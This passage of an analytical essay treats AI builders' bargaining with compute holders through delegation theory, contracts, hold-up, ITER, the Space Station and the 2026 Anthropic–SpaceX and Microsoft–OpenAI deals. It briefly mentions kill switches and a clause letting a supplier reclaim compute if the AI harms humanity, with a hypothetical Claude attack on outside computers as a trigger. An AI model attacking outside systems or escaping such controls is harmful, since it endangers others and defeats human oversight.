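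Jo's contribution is to treat the agent as an organisation with internal disagreements. In her model, a subordinate makes the first decision, and a boss overrules it only if doing so is worth the trouble. Suppose the principal's favourite outcome is at 0, the subordinate's is at 6, and the boss will tolerate anything within 3 of her own favourite. If the boss's favourite is at 1, the subordinate picks 4, the furthest he can go without being overruled. If her favourite is at −3, the furthest he can go is 0, which is what the principal wants. The boss who is further from the principal produces the better result for the principal because her bias offsets the subordinate's.

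A friendly executive at a large cloud company doesn't help builders much if the sales staff who allocate capacity want something else and she rarely overrules them.

Jo reviews tests of the principle, most of them indirect, and the results are mixed. Nobody can measure an agency's preferences well, so researchers have usually compared periods when one party controlled both the legislature and the executive with periods of divided control. One study of major acts of Congress found more delegation under unified control, as the principle predicts, but a study of state welfare programmes from 1935 to 1996 found no such link.

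Applying this work to AI also requires care for a technical reason. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) show in *Spatial Models of Delegation* that surprisingly many results in the field depend on an assumption most authors pass over, that uncertainty about outcomes is the same for every policy. The three designs violate that assumption because their disaster risks range from 1 to 10 per cent.

### A goal that nobody has reason to fight over

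Writers on AI faced the same problem long before powerful AI systems existed. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the builders of a superintelligence should give it the goal of acting on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together", but only where those idealised wishes agree. He meant this as a starting procedure, which could replace itself if people's idealised wishes called for something else.

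One reason he gave was strategic: the builders should avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting goal. If the goal is a list of the programmers' own values, everyone with other values has a reason to stop them or to finish their own AI first. That reason is weaker if the goal refers to everybody's values.

Yudkowsky defended this with a test. Someone who objects to the builders' goal may advise them to choose differently, but may not name himself as the beneficiary, since the builders would strike out the name of anyone who did. Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers asking what they would want an atheist American to do if he were building the superintelligence. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't. The only advice with a chance of being followed is advice that each side would also want its enemies to take, and he thought this led to including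 everyone.

This argument has an obvious gap, because a small team working in secret doesn't need anybody's agreement. It can give the AI its own goals, or those of its friends. Anyone persuaded by this reasoning has to expect rival teams to be persuaded too, and all of them might then be better off with an agreement. But an agreement would require some way of detecting secret projects, and a project that needed only a few programmers would be very hard to detect.

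The objection is weak, however, for builders who depend on a holder, because they can't hide the project from the company whose chips they are using. It would become strong again if better algorithms let a small team do the work on a few chips.

A second difficulty is that a goal people can agree on may be hard to build. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, calls it far too challenging for anyone's first attempt at a smarter-than-human machine. Terms such as "know more" are complicated and full of value judgements, and the system would have to pursue an open-ended mission without supervision. Choosing this goal to win consent could move the project from A towards C, which has wide support but a high chance of disaster.

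Arbital avoids this problem by separating the first system's design from the shared goal. The first system should carry out a limited task and be as simple as possible. The shared goal is a promise about what the project will do next. People can agree on it in advance, before anyone knows whom the answer will favour. The page compares such people to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but would both let an AI settle it by good statistical methods. The promise has the great advantage of leaving the first design unchanged, but it is only as reliable as the builders' word or whatever holds them to it.

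Yudkowsky added a note to the same page in 2023, with credit to Thomas Cederborg, about the danger of a bad fallback. Suppose people negotiate over the AI's goal, and a randomly chosen person decides everything if the talks fail. Suppose also that 1 per cent of people would sincerely like to make a hell for the rest, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good outcome is good. Everyone else expects a value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 if the talks fail, and should accept almost any terms to avoid that, so the 1 per cent could demand nearly everything. This is an extreme form of Romer and Rosenthal's result that whoever suffers least from the fallback gets to shape the agreement.

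### An international project

William MacAskill applies similar reasoning to institutions in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He presents it as unfinished work and says its specifics are almost certainly off-base. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He models the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that began in 1964 to run communications satellites. The nine founding countries would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Several are included because they control essential parts of the chip supply, which makes them resource holders in the sense used here.

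Some of MacAskill's concessions change the engineering. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, although he notes that electricity is generally cheaper there. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If feasible, the project would encrypt the trained model and divide it among the founding countries, so that using it would require two-thirds of them to agree. An engineer working alone would want none of these features. MacAskill includes the kill switches and the divided model so that other countries need not fear that the United States will take over the finished system.

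Other concessions do not change the technical design. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to pass any ordinary decision by itself, which gives it a reason to join. Major decisions, such as the limits on the values developers give the AI or the date of its release, would need the support of two-thirds of the founders as well as two-thirds of the votes, so any four founders could block them. Countries outside the project that agreed not to train frontier models would receive a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the AI, and a promise that nobody would use it to violate their sovereignty.

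MacAskill writes that whether such a project is desirable depends on the realistic alternatives, as the three designs also showed. He expects it to have more legitimacy than an American government project and to put stronger limits on any one country's power, but also to have more bureaucracy and more places from which a spy could steal the model. He worries that it would lead to more concentration of power and less innovation than regulated private companies would.

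His plan also tries to change what happens after a veto by requiring members to ban frontier training outside the project. If the ban worked, four founders could veto a release and delay it without somebody else releasing a worse system in the meantime. The builders could then insist on the safest design. If the ban failed, a veto would mostly delay the more careful project. The plan therefore depends heavily on the ban, which is probably the hardest part to get.

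### What compromise cost ITER and the Space Station

Proposals for joint AI projects often cite other large collaborations as models, including the International Space Station and ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Both show the drawbacks of choosing a design to win the partners' agreement.

ITER has seven members: the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Europe pays about 45 per cent of the construction cost and the others about 9 per cent each. The members deliver roughly nine-tenths of this as finished parts instead of money. Each member can therefore spend its contribution at home and learn to make the parts, which makes the project much easier to defend to its own parliament or treasury.

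An engineer choosing on technical grounds would not divide the work this way. Europe and South Korea share the nine sectors of the reactor's steel vessel, and Europe and Japan share the large magnets around it. These parts must fit together to within millimetres, and the central organisation can't simply dismiss a supplier that another member has chosen. When the members signed the agreement in 2006, they expected construction to cost around €5 billion and the machine to start in about 2016. Under the project's 2024 plan, research operation begins in 2034 and full fusion operation in 2039. The cost has passed €20 billion.

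The division of work isn't to blame for all of this. Nobody had built such a machine before, the pandemic closed factories, and some of the defects that set the project back arose inside a single country's contribution. But the arrangement clearly added places where things could go wrong and made problems harder to fix. In return, the members got a coalition that has held together. Russia kept delivering after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and that winter shipped a ring-shaped magnet that the machine needs. Whether the trade was worth it depends on what the members would have done otherwise. They lost a lot by compromising if one of them would have built a similar reactor alone and faster, but if none would have paid for one, the fair comparison is with no reactor.

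The Space Station's departure from the best design is easier to isolate. When the United States brought Russia into the project in 1993, the partners changed the planned orbit's inclination to the equator from about 28 degrees, which suited launches from Florida, to 51.6 degrees, which Russian rockets could reach. The change reduced the payload of each Space Shuttle flight by several tonnes, and NASA developed a lighter fuel tank to recover some of this.

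Russia also supplied parts that the station couldn't do without. Russia built the first module, Zarya, but the United States paid for it and owned it. Russia was to pay for the next Russian module, Zvezda, which provided living quarters and propulsion. Russia ran short of money, and Zvezda launched in July 2000, more than two years late. Construction of the station had to wait, and NASA built a backup propulsion module that never flew.

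The compromise had benefits that its critics could not have counted on in 1993. After the loss of the Shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, Russian Soyuz capsules kept the station crewed while the Shuttle was grounded for more than two years. Soyuz was then the only way for American astronauts to reach the station from the Shuttle's retirement in 2011 until 2020. The price of a seat rose roughly fourfold, to about $90 million, as one would expect when a buyer has only one supplier.

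Refusal would also have had consequences outside the project. American officials worried that unemployed Russian rocket engineers would sell missile technology abroad. The station gave some of those engineers work, and Russia agreed to tighter limits on missile exports as part of the same improvement in relations. The case is therefore closer to the second version of the three-design example, in which the other side does something dangerous if the deal fails.

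Both projects are weak evidence about how much delay an AI project can accept. A late reactor or a heavier rocket costs money, but nobody dies if the partners take twenty extra years, whereas an AI project in a race might lose everything by being slow. The projects are better evidence about dependence. Builders who let a less trusted holder supply something essential at its own expense should have a backup ready, as NASA did, and should expect to pay for that backup.

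### Setting a safety floor

The builders should have a *safety floor*, a set of requirements that they will not trade away for consent. ITER has one that its members didn't choose by bargaining. They could divide the contracts as they liked, but they couldn't vote to bypass the French nuclear regulator. In early 2022, the regulator refused to let the project start welding the vessel together until it had answered questions about alignment and radiation shielding.

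The minimum *c* in the model of Kartik and colleagues resembles a safety floor, but their proposer lowers it when a veto becomes more likely. That is sensible for features such as speed or choice of chips, but a safety floor that dropped whenever the resource holder seemed reluctant would only be a starting point for negotiation.

To set the level, the builders can start with the case in which refusal means that nobody builds. A design that works with probability *p* and causes a disaster with probability *r* is better than nothing only if *p* > *rD*. In the example, A passes as long as a disaster costs less than 90 times what success is worth, B up to 25 times, and C up to only 5. At *D* = 20 the builders could therefore offer A or B and should refuse to build C, however eager the holder is. (A is still the better offer of the two at that level, because 20 is more than 12.)

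It seems wiser for the builders to set an absolute limit on risk than to accept any design safer than the holder's own plan. If the holder would otherwise build alone at a risk of 10 per cent, any design below 10 per cent does reduce the danger. But a holder that knows the builders will join anything slightly safer than its plan can get them to accept worse designs by making that plan look worse. The builders may also be wrong about the plan, and the holder may be unable to build without their help. They should probably relax the limit only on strong evidence that the holder both can and will go ahead without them.

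The list of minimum requirements should also be short. Each item makes the resource holder less likely to agree, so a requirement belongs on the list only if dropping it would noticeably raise the risk of disaster, or make a disaster harder to detect or stop. Testing for dangerous behaviour before release probably qualifies, but a preferred programming framework does not. Builders are always tempted to present their preferences as safety requirements, and if the holder notices them doing this even once, it will take the real requirements less seriously. Writing the list before the talks start, with a reason for each item, makes it harder for builders to include mere preferences.

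### Concessions that leave the design alone

Above the floor, the builders can often win consent without changing the design. In the example, A beats B on delivery once the chance of consent to A exceeds two-thirds, since 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.60. At that point A is also safer than B. So the builders should ask what, other than a different design, would raise the holder's chance of consenting from 40 per cent to above two-thirds.

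They can work out how much to offer. Suppose success is worth 100 to them, and a payment would raise consent to A to 80 per cent, the same as for B. After consent, A is worth 90 to them before subtracting the payment, and B is worth 75. They could give up to 15 and still do as well as with B, before counting A's lower risk of disaster.

A project can compensate a partner with things other than money. Europe and Japan both wanted to host ITER, and it would have been absurd to move the reactor back and forth or build two. Japan gave up the site in 2005. In return it received a fifth of the research posts, far more than its share of the cost, along with the right to name the first director-general and a research programme in Japan that Europe helped to fund. None of this required changing the reactor. Public credit is even easier to give, and it may matter a great deal to a ministry or a company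 that has to justify its part in the project.

Ownership needs more care, because shares often carry votes that shareholders can use to reopen decisions about the design. MacAskill's plan avoids this by letting companies buy a share of the profits without votes.

Side benefits work best when the resource holder objects to its share of the gains. They may not work if it objects to the design itself or fears losing its power once the project succeeds. The builders can find out which kind of objection it has by offering the technically best design on generous terms alongside a compromise design on ordinary terms, and seeing which one it chooses.

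## Writing a contract the holder may later want to change

The holder may agree to a design and a price, then ask for a new price once the builders have committed themselves. Builders who expect this may never start.

In the earlier example, the project is worth 100, the builders' outside option is 20 and the holder's is 30. Suppose the project is now worth 100 only if the builders first spend 30 fitting their software to the holder's cluster. The work is useless anywhere else, and they can't get the 30 back.

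If the groups bargain only after this work, the 30 doesn't increase the builders' share, because they have lost it whether or not they reach a deal. The even split of the surplus still gives them 45, which leaves 15 after subtracting the 30. This is less than the 20 they could get from their smaller project, so they refuse to begin, although cooperation would yield 100 − 30 = 70 and working separately would yield only 50 in total.

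The holder also loses, because it gets 30 from its other customers instead of the 55 it would have received from the project. A holder that understands this will want to give up some of its power to bargain later.

### Two remedies

Before the builders spend anything, the holder can make a binding promise that the builders will keep at least 50 of the 100. After subtracting the 30 they spend, the builders finish with at least 20, which is what they would get alone. Any promise up to 70 still leaves the holder with at least its outside option of 30. If they settle on 60, each gains 10 over its outside option.

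A second supplier can have the same effect as a promise. Suppose it raises the builders' fallback after the investment from 20 to 30, perhaps because part of the software also runs on its chips. The surplus from dealing with the original holder falls to 100 − (30 + 30) = 40, and the builders get 30 + 20 = 50, or 20 net of their investment. The second supplier has to be available after the builders have done the work. Having many bidders beforehand doesn't help if the finished software runs on only one cluster.

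Oliver Williamson, the economist who did most to develop this line of thought, called that change the "fundamental transformation". In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), he described how a buyer may start with many possible suppliers and end up tied to one, because both sides have made investments that are worth little with anyone else.

### What the contract leaves out

A binding promise has to be written down, and the result may be an *incomplete contract*, one that fails to settle what the parties must do in some circumstances. They may not have thought of the circumstance, or it may have been too expensive to negotiate over. They may also both know what happened but be unable to prove it to a court. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), by Oliver Hart and John Moore, is a standard analysis of what happens when the parties can renegotiate such a contract.

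A small gap in the contract can undo the promise. Suppose the builders agree to pay the holder a fixed 50 from a project worth 100, so they expect to keep 50. Halfway through, they discover that they need a faster network between the chips, which the contract doesn't mention. Without it, the project is worth only 80 and they keep 30. The upgrade would cost the holder almost nothing, but the holder can ask for half of the 20 it adds. The builders then keep 40, or 10 after subtracting the 30 they invested, even though the holder hasn't broken any term of the contract.

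Economists disagree about how much these gaps matter in theory. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that the parties often don't need to describe every event. If they can foresee how much they might gain or lose, they can agree in advance on a procedure that makes each of them reveal what happened. Such procedures tend to be elaborate, though, and the parties must commit not to renegotiate afterwards. Builders and a holder with ordinary lawyers are more likely to decide who may settle whatever the contract leaves out.

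### Owning the cluster

Grossman and Hart called this power *residual control rights* in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), and in their account it belongs to the asset's owner. If the builders owned the cluster, they could install the faster network without asking.

The drawback is that the holder would then have less reason to invest. Suppose the holder can spend 10 on better cooling, which adds 16 to the value of the joint project and would add 12 to what the cluster could earn elsewhere. The spending is worthwhile because it creates 16 at a cost of 10.

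- If the holder owns the cluster, its outside option rises by 12, and it also gets half of the remaining 4. It gains 14 and makes the investment.
- If the builders own the cluster, the 12 improves *their* outside option. The holder gets only half of the remaining 4, which is 2, and it doesn't invest.

Ownership therefore protects one side's investment at the expense of the other's. Grossman and Hart concluded that ownership should go to the party whose investment matters more. Hart and Moore extended the argument to larger groups in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). They found that assets that are useless without each other should have a single owner. For example, if one company owned the chips and another owned the only power line to the building, either one could stop the builders' project.

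Buying also requires money that most builders lack, and they would still depend on the chip manufacturer for replacements.

### Control that shifts on a defined event

The two groups can agree to let control depend on later events instead of giving it permanently to one side. In *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (1992), Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton studied an entrepreneur with no money and an investor who supplies it. The investor cares only about financial returns, while the entrepreneur also cares about other things, such as keeping the firm going. The contract can't specify what to do in every situation, but it can assign control based on a signal that a court can check, such as a missed debt payment. In some cases the best contract leaves the entrepreneur in charge after a good signal and puts the investor in charge after a bad one.

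Venture capitalists use arrangements of this kind. In *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (2003), Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg examined 213 investments by 14 venture capital firms in 119 companies. The contracts often made board seats and votes depend on measures of performance. If a company did badly enough, the investors took full control, and if it did well, the founders kept or gained control.

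Builders and a holder could agree that the builders decide how to use the cluster as long as their system passes certain tests by certain dates, and that the holder may reassign the chips if it fails. This works only if both sides can recognise a failure, and if neither can easily cause or prevent one for its own benefit.

The best-known event clause in AI ran into this problem. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in 2019 and supplied much of its computing power in the following years. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. The clause was meant to keep the most powerful systems under the control of the nonprofit that then governed OpenAI.

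The event that would have ended Microsoft's rights was vaguely defined, and OpenAI, which stood to gain from it, also decided whether it had happened. This arrangement invited disputes. None reached a court, but the two companies rewrote the clause twice. In October 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure its business, which gave Microsoft an opportunity to ask for changes. Under the new terms an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and would cover systems developed after AGI.

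The companies amended the agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of how its technology progresses. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. These terms now depend on dates instead of an event. A court can easily check a date, but a date does not protect anyone against a system that arrives earlier than expected.

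### Supplying in stages

If the builders do the work in stages, they can stop when the holder breaks its promise. Suppose they split the project into three equal parts and invest 10 in each. The holder has promised them 50 in total, or about 16.7 for each part. If it breaks the promise during the first part and they bargain instead, they get 15, which leaves 5 after subtracting their investment. They have received 1.7 less than promised and can refuse to continue. If they had done all the work at once, they would have received 5 less than promised.

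Dividing the project into stages doesn't solve the problem by itself. Without any promise, the builders would still refuse, because they would get 5 from each part, compared with 6.7 from a third of their smaller project. Stages help because the holder wants to keep the later parts, so they help less as the project nears its end. Some work also can't be divided. A training run stopped two-thirds of the way through may be worth much less than two-thirds of a finished model.

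### Notice periods

A notice clause lets either side leave but gives the other time to prepare. Whether the notice is long enough depends on how long a move takes. If the builders need nine months to move to another cluster and get three months' notice, they face six months without enough compute. The holder can then charge them a lot to keep using its cluster for those six months.

A clause that lets both sides leave may seem fair because market prices can move either way, but it is not enough to protect an investment. Suppose the holder's income from other customers starts at 30 and is equally likely to rise to 50 or fall to 10. If either group can leave and renegotiate, the builders net 5 when compute is scarce and 25 when it is cheap. The average is 15, the same as with no promise at all, so the builders still do better with their smaller project.

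Firms that make large specialised investments seem to commit themselves for longer. In *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments* (1987), Paul Joskow studied nearly 300 contracts between coal suppliers and American power companies. The contracts ran longer where the two sides had invested more in dealing with each other, as when a power station stood next to the mine that supplied it. But a long contract also requires the buyer to keep paying when it no longer needs the coal.

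### Pledges

Each side can also hand over something it would lose by breaking its word. Williamson called such pledges "hostages" in *Credible Commitments* (1983). In the example, a holder that has promised the builders 50 can gain 5 by reopening the bargain and getting 55 instead of 50. If it has deposited 6 with a bank and would forfeit that money by reopening the bargain, it has no reason to try.

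The deposit should not go to the builders, since they could then gain by accusing the holder of breaking the contract. A good pledge is valuable to the side that gives it but nearly worthless to the side that receives it. Williamson illustrated this with a king who has two daughters, loves them equally and must send one away as a hostage. He should send the ugly one, because the captor will be less tempted to keep her.

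Even with the pledge, someone has to decide whether the holder has broken its promise before the bank can act. This may be hard if the holder slows the builders' jobs and blames a cooling fault. If the holder instead owns shares in the builders' company, as Amazon does in Anthropic, it can lose money by harming the builders even if nobody proves a breach. But that loss may be small compared with what the holder could gain for its own products.

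### Hold-up in the laboratory

The example assumes that the holder takes everything that bargaining allows. Experiments suggest that people often take less, and that investors expect this.

Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson tested the problem in *Promises, Threats and Fairness* (2004). A seller could invest 60 Swedish kronor to create 100. The buyer then proposed a division of the 100, and if the seller rejected it, both got nothing. If both care only about money, the buyer offers almost nothing and the seller accepts, because the 60 is already spent. A seller who expects this doesn't invest. Even an equal split of the 100 would leave the seller with a loss of 10. For both to gain, the buyer had to offer more than the 60 the seller had invested. An offer of 80, for instance, gave each a profit of 20.

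In some versions the buyer could send a non-binding message before the seller decided, and in others the seller could send one. Ellingsen and Johannesson found that promises and threats both reduced the hold-up problem. Sellers relied as much on their own threats as on the buyers' promises, but the promises turned out to be more credible. The researchers explain this by proposing that people care about both fairness and keeping their word. For a fair-minded person, both motives favor keeping a promise to divide the money fairly, but they conflict after a threat to punish, because carrying out the threat hurts both players.

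In similar games, people don't behave as the simple theory predicts. In *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History* (1995), Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe gave $10 to each member of 32 anonymous pairs. One person could send any amount to the other, the experimenters tripled it, and the recipient could return any amount. Although the theory predicts that nobody sends anything, 30 of the 32 senders did, and the average amount sent was $5.16. Recipients returned $4.66 on average, so sending money was common but, on average, not profitable.

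Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg measured how messages affect cooperation in a two-player game in *Promises and Partnership* (2006). If the first player stayed out, both got $5. If the first player joined, the second could take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or accept $10 and give the first a five-in-six chance of $12. Without messages, 56 per cent of first players joined, and 44 per cent of second players chose the cooperative option. When second players could write to first players beforehand, these figures rose to 74 and 67 per cent.

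This is somewhat reassuring for builders, and they would be foolish not to let the holder make a promise. But a third of the second players still kept the money for themselves when only a few dollars were at stake. A company may behave worse, since its managers owe duties to shareholders and the person who made the promise may have left, or it may behave better because other customers will hear how it behaved.

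### Anthropic and SpaceX

A contract from May 2026 has many of these features. Anthropic agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had bought his AI developer xAI earlier that year. Musk liked to call Anthropic "Misanthropic", and xAI's Grok models compete with Anthropic's Claude.

Anthropic needed compute quickly. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter, while it had planned for 10 times. SpaceX could offer the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis with over 220,000 Nvidia chips, because xAI had already moved its training to a newer data centre.

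SpaceX disclosed the price on 20 May in the prospectus for its share sale. According to the paragraph that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while the capacity came online. Either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The headline of Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the three-year total, which assumed that neither side would end the agreements early.

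A week later, in posts that Gizmodo quotes, Musk corrected the impression of a three-year deal. He called the agreement a "180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter" and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports that he promised not to leave Anthropic "hanging" and to provide a reasonable "off-ramp", but said SpaceX might need the compute back if supply became very tight.

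Malik (2026), in *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, quotes a new sentence in the amended prospectus of 1 June that allowed either side to give 90 days' notice after an initial three months. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* reconciles this with Musk's post by adding the three months to the 90 days, for a minimum of about 180 days. Read literally, Musk's post would have given Anthropic 270 days.

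SpaceX also had to explain to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, why it hadn't filed the contracts themselves. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes its reply. SpaceX argued that it didn't depend substantially on Anthropic, because it could "easily" redeploy the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models, and because either side could leave without penalty. In the terms of the example, SpaceX claimed to have a very good outside option. It had a reason to claim this, since a company must file any contract its business substantially depends on. But compute was scarce, so the claim was probably close to the truth.

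By the time Anthropic filed its own prospectus on 26 October, the two companies had expanded the deal. Cape Fear Advisors set the terms side by side:

| | SpaceX's prospectus, June | Anthropic's prospectus, October |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee once all capacity is running | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Total if nobody leaves early | $43.75 to $46.25 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| End of the full term | May 2029 | during 2029 |
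| Earliest date for giving notice | about August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for another |
| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days |

Anthropic expected all the capacity to be running in December 2026, Hindustan Times reports. The longer period without an exit fits the example, because a customer that relies on a supplier for more has more to lose from a sudden demand. The filings don't show which side asked for it. The protection is also brief, because if either company gave notice as soon as it could, one agreement would end in about April 2027 and the other around the end of May or June.

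Most of Anthropic's other large contracts are much harder to leave. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reported in September, from a confidential draft of the prospectus, that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's planned spending was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The agreement with Microsoft, for example, allowed cancellation only if Microsoft committed a serious breach and did not fix it. Anthropic can leave its agreement with SpaceX more easily, but it also has more reason to fear that SpaceX will end it. Anthropic warned investors that its business could suffer if its compute from outside suppliers was "curtailed, repriced, or terminated".

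#### Reclaiming the compute if the AI does harm

When the deal became public, Musk added a condition in a post on X. Willison quotes him as writing that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

Musk certainly wrote this, but it is much less certain that Anthropic agreed to it. Fortune (2026) noted that the condition was not in the formal press release, and Euronews (2026) added that nobody had confirmed whether it was in the contract. Musk didn't define harm or name anyone who would decide whether it had happened. Willison presumed that Musk would decide and called it a new kind of supply risk for Anthropic.

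If the contract does contain the condition, it is another event clause, with the same weaknesses as the original AGI clause. The event is vague, and the holder would judge whether it had happened. The condition would matter most during the months when neither side can otherwise leave. Once SpaceX can give notice for any reason, the condition adds little unless it lets SpaceX cut Anthropic off at once.

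A supplier's right to stop a dangerous system could benefit everyone else. Anthropic and SpaceX could make this right more credible by naming the specific events that would trigger it, such as a confirmed attack by a Claude model on outside computers, and letting an independent panel decide whether one has occurred.

#### Could SpaceX raise the price?

In July, an X user suggested to Musk that he could kill Anthropic by cutting off its compute, according to Miami Herald's *Elon Musk says he was wrong about Anthropic*. Musk replied that he would never do so in a way that badly damaged the company. As evidence, he said that Tesla had opened its charging network to competitors and that SpaceX had launched rivals' satellites without charging more, Punto Informatico's *Elon Musk elogia la rivale Anthropic, perché?* reports. The same article advises Anthropic to rely on the contract instead of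 on Musk's style.

On a podcast on 8 November, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya argued that if data-centre capacity became scarce, SpaceX could give notice on its contract with Anthropic and then offer a new one at two or three times the price, which Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. IT之家's *马斯克回应 SpaceX 与 Anthropic 算力协议* reports that he expected newly elected Democratic governors to slow data-centre construction, which would make existing data centres more valuable.

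Palihapitiya was describing hold-up. Anthropic now has customers who expect Claude to work every day, and it can't serve them on chips that don't exist yet. Its position will be weakest soon after the contract first allows termination. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic has $213.8 billion of commitments that one side can still terminate or that depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing, and that it expects to pay nearly all of this after September 2027. SpaceX could give notice months before much of the capacity covered by those commitments is ready.

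The size of the increase is harder to believe. Doubling the fee would bring it to about $6.2 billion a month, and tripling it to $9.3 billion. Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $5.7 billion a month. That revenue was growing fast, but a supplier can't charge more than its compute is worth to the customer, and Anthropic could serve fewer people rather than pay the higher fee.

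The same day, Musk replied that the clause works both ways. He said that SpaceX's revenue would fall if compute became plentiful and cheap, and that neither side had grounds to complain about a gamble both had accepted. He was right about the contract. SpaceX also has a lot to lose, since a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5 per cent of its third-quarter revenue. Anthropic disclosed that short-term compute costs it significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, so it has its own reason to leave as other capacity arrives.

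But his answer doesn't remove the problem. As the example of notice periods showed, a clause can treat both sides equally and still expose the one that has built its business around the supply. Anthropic can limit the danger by treating the SpaceX chips as temporary and using them only for work it could move or pause within 90 days.

Some signs suggest that it sees them this way. On 11 November, a summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts circulated on X with the claim that the SpaceX contract would not last beyond mid-2027. Neither company confirmed it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. As of 17 November, there was no report that either side had given notice.

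### OpenAI and Cursor

SpaceX had meanwhile faced the same difficulty as a customer. It bought Cursor, whose coding program uses AI models, including OpenAI's. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models because of the purchase, and proposed 12 November as the shut-off date. That gave Cursor 76 days' notice, slightly less than in the Anthropic contracts.

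OpenAI was the resource holder here and Cursor was the builder. Cursor's product hadn't changed, but its new owner also owned one of OpenAI's competitors. This gave OpenAI a reason to stop supplying Cursor that it didn't have when Cursor became a customer. Cursor had some protection because it also offered models from other developers. A builder with only one supplier would have been in serious trouble.

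Builders can prepare for this by asking for a clause on changes of ownership, which companies routinely include in other contracts. The clause could guarantee supply for a year after either side is sold, giving the builders time to rewrite their software for another model. Because the holder might have to supply a competitor during that year, the builders would have to offer a higher price or let the holder limit what the new owner can see and do.

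## Getting honest answers about costs, skills and intentions

In the earlier examples, both groups knew the holder could earn 30 by renting its compute to someone else. Usually only the holder knows this figure, and the holder has a reason to exaggerate it.

Suppose the holder would earn either 30 or 60 elsewhere, and the builders think each is equally likely. We call the holder *cheap* in the first case and *dear* in the second. The compute is worth 80 to the builders because it raises the value of their project from 20 to 100. They can make one offer, and the holder accepts if the offer at least matches what it would earn elsewhere.

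- An offer of 60 always succeeds and leaves the builders 20 better off.
- An offer of 30 succeeds half the time. It leaves them 50 better off when it succeeds, so 25 on average.

Builders who want the highest average gain offer 30, and half the time they lose a deal that would have created a surplus of 20. This is a simple case of *adverse selection*, the problem that private information causes before a deal. An honest high-cost holder loses the deal because a low-cost holder could pretend to have high costs.

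The two groups' average joint gain can rise when the low-cost holder's cost goes up. If that cost were 45 instead of 30, the low offer would bring the builders only 17.5 on average, so they would offer 60 and always get the compute. The average joint gain would rise from 25 to 27.5. Manea and Maskin (2020) give an example with the roles reversed, in which a seller doesn't know what a buyer will pay. When the keener type of buyer values the good at 7, the seller does best to charge 7 and lose half the sales. When that value falls to 5, the seller does better to charge 3 and sell to everyone, and the average joint gain rises from 3.5 to 4.

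### Asking with a menu

The builders can do better by offering a choice of quantities. Suppose half the compute costs the holder half as much to supply (15 or 30) and is worth 48 to the builders. They offer these two packages:

| | Payment | Cheap holder's profit | Dear holder's profit | Builders' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the compute | 30 | 15 | 0 | 18 |
| All the compute | 45 | 15 | −15 | 35 |

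The high-cost holder takes the first package. The low-cost holder is indifferent between the two, so a payment slightly above 45 is enough to make it choose the second. The builders gain 26.5 on average, compared with 25 from their best single offer, and they always get some compute.

Economists call this *screening*. The holder never has to state its costs, because its choice reveals them. The builders give up value in two ways to get this information. They leave a low-cost holder a profit of 15, called its *information rent*. They also buy only half the compute from a high-cost holder, although buying all of it would create a joint surplus of 20 instead of 18. If they bought more from a high-cost holder, the first package would become more attractive to a low-cost holder, and they would have to pay that holder more to choose the second.

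The menu works only if the builders can commit to it. When a holder picks the half package, the builders learn that its costs are high. They will then want to buy the other half of the compute too, because it is worth 32 to them and would cost the holder 30 to provide. A low-cost holder that expects this will pretend to have high costs, sell each half for 30, and make a profit of 30 instead of 15.

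### The revelation principle

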